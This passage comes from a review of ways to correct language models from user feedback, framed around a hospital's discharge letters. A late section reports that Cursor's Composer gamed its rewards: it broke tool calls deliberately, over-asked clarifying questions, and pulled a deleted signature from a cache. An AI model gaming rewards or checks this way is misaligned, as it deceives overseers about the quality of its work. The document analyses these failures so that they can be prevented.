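Separate entries did better on AppWorld. The average score rose from 42.4% to 59.4% when the Reflector had the correct answers, and to 57.2% when it had only signals such as whether the agent's code had run. Results on financial tasks were less consistent. Without correct answers, updating the playbook during the test raised accuracy on formula questions from 67.5% to 78.5%, but lowered accuracy on labelling items in financial reports from 70.7% to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to misleading feedback.

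None of this feedback came from people. The hospital has an advantage because a doctor's correction is closer to a correct answer than to a model's guess. But edits that the notes don't support could still cause the Reflector to produce a false lesson.

An instruction that stands alone is easy to remove. But if a model has merged five corrections into one instruction and the hospital withdraws one of them, somebody has to reword the instruction, so the hospital needs a link from each instruction to the corrections it came from. *MindMemOS* keeps such links when it merges stored memories.

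### Sending requests to a separate corrector

A second model can apply a correction that the main model might ignore. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system, FBNet, built around a model that lists the steps of everyday tasks. One plan for seeing an alligator allowed "drive to the zoo" and "get in the car" to happen in either order, and a person objected that you get in a car before driving. The second model turned the objection into an edit that put the steps in order, and ordinary software applied the edit. FBNet also stored the objection with the faulty plan and reused it when a new plan's similarity score with the stored one was at least 0.9.

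Crowdworkers wrote the objections, and the researchers trained the corrector on 843 examples. When FBNet received the objection written for the plan, it produced exactly the expected edit 38% of the time, against 3.5% for a corrector that received no objection. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 30 points. Tandon and colleagues read 50 of the failures and judged about half to be valid edits that were worded differently, which would put the true success rate near 70%. With an objection from an unrelated plan, exact matches fell to 3%, so retrieving the wrong correction removed the whole benefit.

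They also tested whether old objections helped with new plans. They made 72 new plans by altering earlier ones, for example by changing a bus to a train. Reused objections raised exact matches from 6.9% to 16.7%, a difference of only about seven plans (from about 5 to 12). The abstract gives this gain as up to 7 points and the results section as 10. Objections written for the new plan itself reached only 22.2%.

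Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, separated the decision to apply a correction from the work of applying it. Their system, SERAC, stores a list of corrections. For each request $x$, a scope classifier $g$ estimates the probability that each stored correction applies. The system takes the correction with the highest probability, $z^*$, and returns

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge 0.5 \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

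where $f$ is the main model and $h$ is a corrector that reads the request and the correction together.

With ten corrections active, SERAC gave the corrected answer to 98.6% of the questions they covered on a standard test and changed 0.9% of unrelated answers. When the main model, T5-large, instead received the retrieved correction in its input, it gave the corrected answer only 48.7% of the time. T5-large predates models that follow prompt instructions well, so the gap is probably smaller today.

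In the question-answering tests, SERAC's corrector was much smaller than the main model, and a hospital wouldn't want such a small model to write whole discharge letters. FBNet fits better because the main model would write the letter and the corrector would propose an edit to the allergy line. The hospital can withdraw a correction from either system by deleting it from the store. SERAC's classifier and corrector don't need retraining after a deletion, and they can also work with a new main model.

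The method in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* looks similar but has no list of corrections to delete from. It adds a module that adjusts the scores the frozen model gives to possible next words, and training determines both the adjustments and their overall strength. The hospital could switch the module off but, as with retraining, couldn't withdraw the penicillin correction alone.

### Blocking or editing outputs by rule

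An output rule checks the finished draft. For example, if the letter contains "no known drug allergies" and any note records a rash or reaction near the name of a drug, the software could hold the letter and show the doctor both passages. The rule works whether or not the model follows instructions. The hospital can test it on last year's letters without generating new text. It can also switch the rule on within minutes, which makes rules useful in an emergency.

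Simple rules match words, so small differences in wording cause errors. This one would miss a letter that says "NKDA", a common abbreviation for no known drug allergies, and it would wrongly hold a letter whose notes say "no rash after penicillin". The hospital can add the abbreviation to the rule. Negation is harder to handle, and the hospital might end up using a second model to judge whether the notes describe a real reaction.

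Editing is riskier than blocking. Suppose the rule replaced the line with "allergic to penicillin (rash)" and the same letter prescribed amoxicillin, a penicillin. The letter would then record the allergy and prescribe a drug that could trigger it. FBNet's software also applies its edits mechanically, but only after a trained model has chosen an edit for that particular plan. A fixed rule should edit only where the change can't affect anything else in the letter, such as spelling out an abbreviation.

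Blocking takes staff time. If the rule holds 5% of 5,000 letters a month and each takes a minute to check, doctors spend about four hours a month on these checks. If most of the alarms are false, doctors will probably start dismissing them without reading them.

### How often a patch reaches the right requests

Retrieved corrections and separate correctors both depend on software that decides whether a patch applies. Suppose a patch should apply to 200 of 10,000 requests, and retrieval selects it for 90% of those and for 1% of the other 9,800. The patch is then used correctly on 180 requests, missed on 20, and used wrongly on 98, so only about 65% of its 278 uses are correct.

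In general, if a share $p$ of requests falls within the scope, and retrieval catches a share $r$ of those and fires wrongly on a share $w$ of the others, then

$$\text{share of uses that are right} = \frac{rp}{rp + w(1-p)}.$$

The share of right uses falls quickly as the scope narrows. If only 20 of the 10,000 requests were in scope, the same software would make 18 right uses and about 100 wrong ones, so 15% would be right. A patch for a rare drug interaction has this problem even when the retrieval software is good.

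The hospital can adjust the similarity threshold that a stored correction must pass. The rates below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | In-scope requests caught | Wrong firing rate | Right uses | Missed | Wrong uses | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.2% | 140 | 60 | 20 | 88% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 180 | 20 | 98 | 65% |
| Loose | 98% | 5% | 196 | 4 | 490 | 29% |

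Moving from the strict to the middle threshold adds 40 right uses and 78 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a missed case does at least twice as much harm as a wrong use. Moving from the middle to the loose threshold adds 16 right uses and 392 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a missed case does about 25 times as much harm as a wrong use.

Those ratios differ too much between patches for one threshold to suit the whole memory. The instruction "Check the nursing notes before writing that a patient has no allergies" does almost no harm in a letter that didn't need it, so the hospital could use the loose threshold or include it for every letter. A fact about one patient, such as the penicillin allergy, belongs in that patient's chart because no similarity threshold is safe for it.

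Averages also hide errors on requests that look in scope but aren't. Mitchell and colleagues measured SERAC's classifier on a fact-checking task that included such look-alikes, for example a claim about 1995 to 2017 when the stored correction covered 1995 to 2018. The classifier recognised 90.9% of in-scope claims and rejected 99.3% of unrelated ones, but only 70.6% of look-alikes. Suppose the hospital's software had those rates and 500 of the 9,800 out-of-scope requests were look-alikes. It would apply the patch correctly to about 182 requests and wrongly to about 212, of which 147 would be look-alikes.

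Applying a correction to a question it doesn't cover can do a lot of damage. In a test with harder questions, SERAC's corrector gave the right answer to only 4.2% of the questions that resembled corrected ones but should have gone to the main model. Adding an irrelevant correction to a capable model's prompt is probably less harmful than sending the question to the wrong model, because the capable model may well ignore the correction.

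These figures are also for a single patch. If 100 patches are each wrongly applied to 1% of requests, independently, about 63% of requests will receive at least one irrelevant patch. SERAC limits this by using only the best match. A hospital could retrieve at most about three patches per letter, but that would leave at least one problem unpatched in a letter with four known problems.

### When retrieval misses a patch

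Similarity search can miss a relevant correction when the same mistake appears in different words. In one of Madaan and colleagues' tasks, GPT-3 judged everyday situations. Filling in a false time sheet and telling your parents you're studying when you're at a party have few words in common, but both involve lying to authority. Accuracy on this task was 34.4% with no memory, 38.5% with an ordinary similarity search, and 45.2% when a small model first guessed what the relevant feedback would say and the software searched for that.

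A hospital's system could also miss a patch stored under "penicillin" when the next patient's notes say "amoxicillin". Matching by meaning may connect the two drugs, while matching exact words is better for dose figures and drug codes. *ERSkill* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a router to choose a retrieval routine for each question. Some routines match words or meanings, and others follow links between people or events. With two language models, its answers to questions about stored histories scored 61.3% and 61.1% on average, against 53.4% and 53.7% for the best competing methods. A model judged the answers, and the questions weren't about corrections. Giving three of the competing methods ERSkill's memory changed their scores by between −4.6 and +2.2 points, so most of the advantage seems to come from choosing how to search.

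The hospital can find missed retrievals by storing a short test list with each patch, perhaps ten requests that should trigger it and ten that shouldn't. It should rerun the list whenever it changes the search software. With 300 patches, that means 6,000 searches, which take little compute because they don't involve generating letters. Chen and colleagues apply a similar check and generally reject a new set of routines if it lowers scores on held-out questions by more than a small margin. For severe errors, the hospital shouldn't rely on similarity at all. It can attach the instruction to every discharge letter or use an output rule as a backup.

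### Contradictory and expired patches

Madaan and colleagues let only one user at a time teach their system, and noted that a shared memory would have to handle incompatible entries. Suppose the surgical ward has stored "list blood thinners as paused" and cardiology has stored "list blood thinners as current". A letter for a patient who moves between the two wards may trigger both entries, and the one the model follows may vary from draft to draft. Using only the best match, as SERAC does, produces one answer but hides the conflict.

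*MindMemOS* checks for contradictions offline, in a process its developers call dreaming, and archives records that newer ones have clearly replaced. They tested this on a benchmark where later statements contradict earlier ones and count as true. With GPT-5-mini, dreaming raised accuracy from 54.5% to 58.5% and archived 22.5% of the active memories. Accuracy was 92% on questions about a single fact but only 25% on questions that required linking several. A hospital also needs the system to link facts, since "allergic to penicillin" should affect what the letter says about amoxicillin.

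The benchmark rewards the newest statement even when it's false. In one case, the memory contained a true statement that Nobuhiro Watsuki is famous for *Rurouni Kenshin* and a false one that he is famous for *The Fairly OddParents*. The system gave the true answer before dreaming and the false one afterwards, which the benchmark scored as an improvement. If a hospital's software followed the same rule, it could archive a pharmacist's correction from Monday because a tired doctor entered a conflicting one on Friday. The software should therefore give the author's authority more weight than the date. If two authors have equal authority, it should use neither patch until somebody decides between them. If either answer could harm a patient, it should also flag the affected letters in the meantime.

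A patch can also go out of date without contradicting anything in the memory. Suppose a faulty machine produces false high potassium readings for a week, and a doctor stores the instruction "leave high potassium results out of the summary". Once the laboratory repairs the machine, the instruction hides real and dangerous results. An expiry date prevents this, but automatic expiry can bring back an error that a patch was still preventing. The hospital could let formatting patches expire automatically and require the owner of a safety patch to renew or withdraw it by a fixed date. If the owner has left, the decision should pass to a named role such as the ward pharmacist.

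### Instructions that apply too widely

Rewriting a correction as a general instruction can remove the condition that made it right. A model asked to condense the allergy corrections might produce "never write that a patient has no known allergies". Letters for patients who really have none would then omit a statement that the next doctor needs. The mistake is visible only when someone compares the instruction with the original case.

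Plausible general advice can make a model perform worse. *MindMemOS* reports that agents completed 51.3% of a set of spreadsheet tasks with no written guidance and 48.0% with an initial guide not adapted to those tasks. After the system revised the guide using records of earlier attempts, success rose to 55.3%, or to 57.2% when it also had access to scores. These are averages over three runs, and the initial drop is small, but it suggests that a hospital should test each new instruction against having no instruction.

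The comparison should include look-alikes, cases that resemble the corrected one but where the correction would be wrong. In the age query from *CounterMem*, changing "above 18" to "at least 18" is right when the request includes people aged 18 and wrong when it says "strictly above". Pu and colleagues tested such look-alikes and report that applying verified corrections to unsuitable cases can reverse the gains. For the allergy instruction, a look-alike would be a patient whose notes say that an allergy clinic ruled out a suspected penicillin allergy. The hospital should store that case with the instruction, both as a test and as an example for the model to read.

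If an instruction fails on look-alikes, the hospital can add a condition or go back to retrieving the original corrections. But an instruction with six exceptions is hard for a pharmacist to check and may be hard for a model to follow. Some errors persist however carefully someone words the instruction, and those are candidates for retraining.

### Growing memories and prompts

Eric Mitchell, SERAC's lead author, estimated in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023) that a large model with many users could need hundreds to thousands of updates every day. Storing them takes little space, at about 3 kilobytes per SERAC correction, but searching the memory and processing patches with every request takes computation. If a hospital added 400 instructions of 40 tokens each to every prompt, the model would process 16,000 extra tokens per letter, or 80 million a month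 for 5,000 letters. Retrieving only the five most relevant instructions for each letter would reduce the monthly total to one million.

Caching, in which the provider reuses computation from an earlier prompt, makes long prompts cheaper. In Zhang and colleagues' test with GPT-5.1, the cache supplied 91.8% of input tokens, which cut input costs by 82.6%. Caching works best when successive prompts start with the same text, so the hospital should put its permanent instructions first and the patches it retrieves for each letter after them.

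Researchers disagree on whether long prompts also make answers worse. *GenericAgent* (2026) argues that models have more trouble using information in the middle of a long prompt and that irrelevant material competes for their attention. Zhang and colleagues argue that models benefit from long, detailed contexts and can pick out what matters, but accept that some tasks need only a short instruction. MemPrompt's results support both sides, since the long list did much worse than retrieval on word questions and slightly better on unscrambling. The difference may depend on how much of the prompt is relevant. Many entries in a playbook for one set of apps will be relevant to any given task, but most of a hospital's 400 patches have nothing to do with a particular patient's letter.

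A memory can also accumulate entries that make it less useful overall. Pu and colleagues tested saved memories after up to 200 source tasks. Scores with ReasoningBank, an earlier system that stores general strategies, rose at first and then fell as it processed more tasks. Scores with CounterMem, which checks new records for duplicates and conflicts and holds at most 200 records, kept rising. The two systems differ in several other ways, so the cap may not explain the result.

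Pruning is the usual remedy. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents as their context grows, includes strategies such as removing old material by rule and moving notes into files the model can open when needed. The simplest rule for a hospital would be to delete any patch the software hasn't retrieved for three months. That would remove the patch for a drug interaction that occurs twice a year and keep every patch about abbreviations. Counting how often each patch helped or harmed has the same weakness, because a rarely used patch has few chances to prove useful.

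The hospital should therefore exempt patches for severe errors from automatic pruning and have a pharmacist review them, even though the exempt part of the memory will keep growing. A larger memory may also weaken the model's safeguards, so the exemption shouldn't cover every patch that its author calls important. Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodically training a copy of the main model to imitate the patched system, so that the memory can be emptied.

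## Retraining on accumulated corrections

When patches are no longer enough, the hospital can retrain the model. Suppose 2,000 corrections have passed its filters, and each record holds the notes, the model's draft, the signed letter and sometimes the doctor's reason. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the notes and the signed letter, while preference training also uses the rejected draft. Self-distillation gives the correction to one copy of the model and trains another copy to imitate the first. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for how the doctor reacted, not corrected text.

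### Supervised fine-tuning on corrected text

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the signed letter, given the notes and the tokens before it. For $n$ records with requests $x_i$ and corrected texts $y_i'$, it looks for the parameters that maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_i' \mid x_i).$$

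The method needs few resources, and it suits records in which the editor brought the whole text up to the hospital's standard. But it treats the whole letter as correct. If the doctor fixed the allergy line but overlooked a wrong dose, training makes the model more likely to produce both the corrected line and the wrong dose.

Most of a signed letter is also text that the model wrote. If a doctor changes six words in a 400-word letter, the other 98.5% comes from the model's draft. When the hospital moves to a better model, training it on old letters would teach it to write like its predecessor. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) saw a strong version of this effect in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. They fine-tuned a small recent model, Qwen3-4B, on answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had given to real users. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a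 model compares answers, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Signed letters should do less harm, because nobody had corrected those answers and users had complained in more than half of the conversations.

### Preference training on rejected and corrected outputs

Preference training compares the signed letter with the draft it replaced. The most common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss for each pair:

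$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y'$ is the signed letter, $y$ the rejected draft and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before retraining. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each log-ratio measures how much more or less probable a text has become since retraining began, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that change.

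At the start, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the signed letter is about 7.4 times as probable as before, a log-ratio of +2, and the draft is about a twentieth as probable, a log-ratio of −3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, the loss has fallen to 0.474.

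The two log-ratios would have to differ by about 22.5 to bring the loss down to 0.1. With $\beta = 0.5$, a difference of 4.5 would be enough. A small $\beta$ therefore pushes the model away from its old behaviour for longer.

Preference training suits edits because any text the draft and the corrected version share before the first change cancels out of the loss. If the draft and the signed letter are identical up to the allergy line, only the text from that line onward affects the loss. However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. A log-ratio of −1 for the signed letter and −6 for the draft gives the same loss, 0.474, as +2 and −3. In the first case the signed letter has become less probable, so the model may write a third version that no doctor has seen.

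Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compared the two methods on edits to summaries and e-mails. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated a user with hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. "Strong" users fixed everything they disliked, while "weak" users fixed only a random part of it. The researchers trained on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited e-mails, then measured how much editing a strong user did per word of draft on 200 new drafts.

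| Method | Summaries, complete edits | Summaries, partial edits | E-mails, complete edits | E-mails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Supervised fine-tuning on complete edits reduced the editing of summaries by 43%, but fine-tuning on partial edits hardly reduced it at all. Misra and colleagues had predicted this from theory. Fine-tuning copies the edited text, so the improvement stops where the editors stopped, while a preference pair only has to show which version is better. On e-mails, DPO did equally well whether users made complete or partial edits, but on summaries with complete edits it did worse than no retraining. Models trained with DPO, alone or in combination, also tended to repeat themselves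 until they reached the length limit, and the researchers trimmed the repetition before scoring.

Adding the two losses worked far better on summaries but did not help with e-mails that had partial edits. Misra and colleagues also tried keeping all the trained models and using live edits to choose among them. This approach fell short of the best method by at most 0.159, compared with 0.161 for the combined loss, which is practically a tie. A hospital can check whether its doctors' edits are partial by giving a sample of signed letters to a second doctor. If that doctor changes a lot more, the edits are partial and fine-tuning alone is a poor choice. The users in this study were simulated, though, and real doctors may leave errors in less random ways.

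### Self-distillation

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another model, the teacher, assigns to each possible next token. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy or near-copy of the student with extra information in its prompt. At the hospital, the teacher would receive the notes and the doctor's objection, while the student would receive only the notes. Training moves the student toward writing, from the notes alone, what it would have written if it had also received the objection.

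Kleine Buening and colleagues do this with users' follow-up messages. They score each token of the original answer by how much the user's message changes its probability:

$$A_i = \log\frac{p_i^{\text{with}}}{p_i^{\text{without}}}$$

Here $p_i^{\text{with}}$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $i$, given the preceding tokens, when its prompt includes the user's message, and $p_i^{\text{without}}$ is the probability when it doesn't. Suppose the model assigns the word "no" in "no known drug allergies" a probability of 0.60, which drops to 0.03 when the prompt includes the doctor's objection, "the nurse recorded a rash after penicillin". The score is $\log(0.03/0.60)$, or about −3.0, so training makes the word less probable. The discharge date is equally probable either way, so its score is close to zero. One sentence from the doctor can therefore train the model on the right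 few words without anyone rewriting the letter.

This works only if the notes mention the rash. If the patient mentioned it only at the bedside, the teacher has a fact that is missing from the student's input, and the student may learn to guess at allergies. The edits that Jeong and colleagues found unsupported by the inputs are as dangerous here as in fine-tuning.

Some evidence from real user conversations supports self-distillation. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations that showed signs of feedback. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions exactly rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, with no loss on the other main tests. Training on an unfiltered random sample of the same size raised the win rate only to 50.7% and slightly lowered the score on hard mathematics and coding prompts.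 Filtering for feedback therefore nearly doubled the gain in win rate. These gains are small and were measured on benchmarks, and nobody asked the users whether the retrained model served them better.

#### Learning from demonstrations

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (January 2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues gave the teacher an expert's answer to each request instead of an objection. The student writes its own answer, the teacher scores every token of it, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The training text is *on-policy*, meaning that the model being trained wrote it. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain that this helps because a fixed expert answer gives no guidance on how to continue after a wrong step that the expert never took.

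Shenfeld and colleagues mostly used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in their experiments. On requests that required the right software tool, the model alone succeeded 42% of the time and the teacher 100%. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a fine-tuned model did, with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical.

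The researchers then taught the model about natural disasters from 2025, which it couldn't have known about. After self-distillation, it answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. When one model learned three skills in a row, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while fine-tuning damaged each skill once training on the next one began.

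An unmodified model with the right article in its prompt scored 91% on the disaster questions and 100% on the indirect ones. For plain facts, then, a fast loop with perfect retrieval was at least as good as the best retraining, although real retrieval can miss the right article.

The method's performance depends on how well the model uses the information in its prompt. It did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but better by four points at 7 billion parameters and seven points at 14 billion. It needed about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and took about four times as long. The student also copied phrases like "Based on the text..." from the teacher, which had been given a text the student didn't have, until the researchers excluded the first few tokens from training. The demonstrations came from existing datasets, so the study doesn't show how well the method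 works with hurried or incomplete corrections, such as a tired doctor's half-finished edit.

#### Learning from written criticism

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) studies critiques that are available during training but not when the model is in use. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempts a task, receives a critique and tries again. One method, self-distillation, then trains the model to produce the second attempt straight away, giving more weight to better attempts. The other method adds training in which the model predicts the critique.

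Good feedback can stop a model from learning, a problem the first method addresses. Reinforcement learning usually compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. If the critique makes second attempts succeed 95% of the time, and each group has eight second attempts, all eight succeed in 66% of groups. Every score then equals the average, so the model learns nothing from those groups, although its first attempts may still be poor. Song and colleagues therefore compare second attempts with the average score of the first attempts.

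One baseline was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a standard form of reinforcement learning that uses only a reward and a group average. Another was Feedback Descent, which uses feedback to improve text without changing the model's parameters. The table gives scores on first attempts, without any critique.

| Task | Untrained | Feedback Descent | GRPO | Self-distillation | Predicting the critique |
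|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 5.5% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 41.5% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing (LitBench, out of 10) | 4.20 | 8.25 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Changing text alone did not help with the puzzles, but it achieved almost 90% of the best method's gain in story writing. A discharge letter involves both style and inference from scattered notes, so a hospital might find that text changes improve the style but that the inference requires retraining. When the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, the models learned less, which fits Don-Yehiya and colleagues' finding that detailed objections help more. No human corrected the models in this study. The critiques came from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the learner, and a model also scored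 the stories.

### When self-distillation damages a model

Two papers from July 2026 found that the method can do serious harm. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, one after another, and compared self-distillation with GRPO. After the first subject, self-distillation scored 56.4% on competition mathematics, against 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% before training. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. GRPO finished above the starting point in every category.

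The teacher's own updates made things worse. In many versions of the method, the teacher slowly follows the student to benefit from what it has learned. When the teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step, the model's performance collapsed after the third subject and stayed near zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loop in which the teacher absorbs the student's quirks and then teaches them back. A frozen teacher avoids the loop but goes out of date. In their mathematics experiments, the best compromise was to copy the student into the teacher every ten steps and freeze the teacher in between. This averaged 72.9% on five benchmarks, against 71.9% for a frozen teacher and 65.3% for the 5% updates.

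The damage was greatest on tasks that moderately resembled the training tasks. Training on mathematics lowered the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 62.9% to 58.7%, while scores on very different tasks mostly improved. A hospital that retrains on discharge letters should therefore worry most about how the model handles referral and clinic letters, and a test of general knowledge could miss this damage.

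It isn't clear why Shenfeld and colleagues found stable learning over three skills while Wang and colleagues found a collapse over four subjects. Part of the answer is the choice of baseline, since self-distillation may well forget less than fine-tuning and more than GRPO. But that doesn't explain the collapse. A moving teacher doesn't explain it on its own either, because Shenfeld and colleagues generally used one too. The models, the tasks and the teacher's extra information also differed. GRPO's better record is of limited use to a hospital because the tasks in these experiments had answers that software could check.

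In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When the teacher was given full solutions to mathematics problems, all five got worse on competition problems. The smallest fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, and the least affected from 61.2% to 60.4%. When the teacher was a larger model without the solution, the smallest model improved to 39.2%. When the larger teacher also had the solution, the smallest model dropped to 35.0%. So the solution caused the decline, and a hint that contained only the final answer caused a smaller one.

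The proposed explanation is that a teacher model given the solution doesn't need to reconsider, so it assigns low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which mark points where a model reconsiders. The student learns to reconsider less, even though it doesn't have the solution at test time. Performance dropped mainly when the models were allowed very long answers. With short limits, the retrained models did as well as before or better.

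A hospital could cause the same problem with its best corrections. A teacher that has already been given the information about the penicillin rash doesn't need to search the nursing notes, so a student that imitates its reasoning may stop searching too. This is a conjecture, because nobody in these studies trained a model on clinical letters. Some evidence points the other way. Shenfeld and colleagues improved a reasoning model's score on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, and its answers became only 9% shorter, whereas fine-tuning lowered its score to 23.5%. Those questions probably needed less backtracking than competition mathematics. Kaur and colleagues found that switching off the written reasoning during training preserved the average score, and a hospital could easily try this.

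#### Placing hints where the error occurred

A more selective signal might avoid some of this damage. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared full reference solutions with critiques, written by a frozen model, that followed the trained model's own reasoning step by step. The critiques did better than the reference solutions by 5.27 points and better than GRPO by 16.11. They found that the critiques mainly changed the tokens where the reasoning had gone wrong.

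Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used a similar idea to train its coding model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a long task in which the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives the error "Tool not found" and carries on. One bad call among hundreds barely affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the wrong tool and more likely to choose a valid one. For that turn only, the model with the hint acts as a teacher for the model without it. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole task.

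To use this method, the hospital would insert "check the nursing notes" just before the allergy line and train only on that line. The hint names a place to look without giving the answer, which Kaur and colleagues' results suggest is safer. Cursor reports using the method for coding style, communication and tool errors, but it publishes no comparison with and without the method and doesn't say that the hints came from users.

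### Reinforcement learning from users' reactions

Reinforcement learning turns each user reaction into a number, called the reward, and trains the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. It suits products with huge numbers of users who react to outputs without rewriting them.

Cursor first used it on Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

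$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by making only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all of the benefit came from not showing bad suggestions.

That result is fine for a code editor, where showing no suggestion does little harm. In a discharge letter, a reward of zero for saying nothing would train the model to leave out any allergy it was unsure about.

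#### Cursor's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a larger system, which Cursor uses to train its coding agent, Composer. Cursor begins each cycle by collecting billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model. Software converts the users' responses into rewards, and training on these rewards updates all the model's parameters. Engineers then run the new version through tests, including the company's own CursorBench, and release it if they see no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

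Speed matters because this kind of reinforcement learning assumes that the model being trained produced the data. After an update, the old sessions come from an earlier version of the model. With a short cycle, nearly all the data comes from the current version. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues add that training on older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

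Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions at the same time. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or confidence intervals, and doesn't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. But unlike almost all other results in this field, the figures come from real users at work.

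#### How Composer exploited its rewards

Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor's software originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make broken calls on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never earned a negative reward.

A model can sometimes get a higher reward by breaking a call than by making an honest attempt. Suppose success gives a reward of +1, failure gives −1, and a broken call gives 0. If the model has a 30% chance of success, the average reward for an honest attempt is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so breaking the call is better. The same is true whenever the chance of success is below half. Cursor removed this advantage by counting broken calls as negative examples.

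Because of another flaw in the reward, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Asking is often sensible, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the rate of editing fell steeply. The engineers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

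A hospital could easily create both flaws. If its software excludes drafts that fail a formatting check, a model could learn to fail the check on difficult patients. If the reward is based on how much text doctors leave unchanged, a model could write "see notes for allergies" in every letter, which gives the doctor nothing to correct.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward exploits are a bigger risk with live users but also easier to catch, because people who need working code will notice them. This seems partly right, since Composer 2.5 also found exploits in artificial tasks, where no user could complain. In one case, it recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache. But the argument holds only for failures that users can see, such as a coding assistant that keeps asking questions. It doesn't apply to an error like a missing allergy, which a doctor may never notice.

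The hospital also has too few letters to detect a small improvement quickly. Suppose doctors correct 2% of letters and a new model would reduce that to 1.8%. To detect the difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital would need about 73,000 letters from each model. At 5,000 letters a month, collecting both sets would take more than two years. The hospital is better off with methods that learn from the content of each correction.

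### Matching the method to the data

| What the hospital has | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Letters that experts have fully corrected | Supervised fine-tuning | The model copies errors that the editor missed and forgets other skills |
| Drafts paired with partly corrected versions | Preference training, perhaps with a fine-tuning term | Both versions become less probable; repetitive text |
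| Specific objections without corrected text, and a model that uses them well | Self-distillation | The model imitates knowledge that it won't have in use |
| Very large numbers of reactions | Reinforcement learning | The model exploits flaws in the reward |

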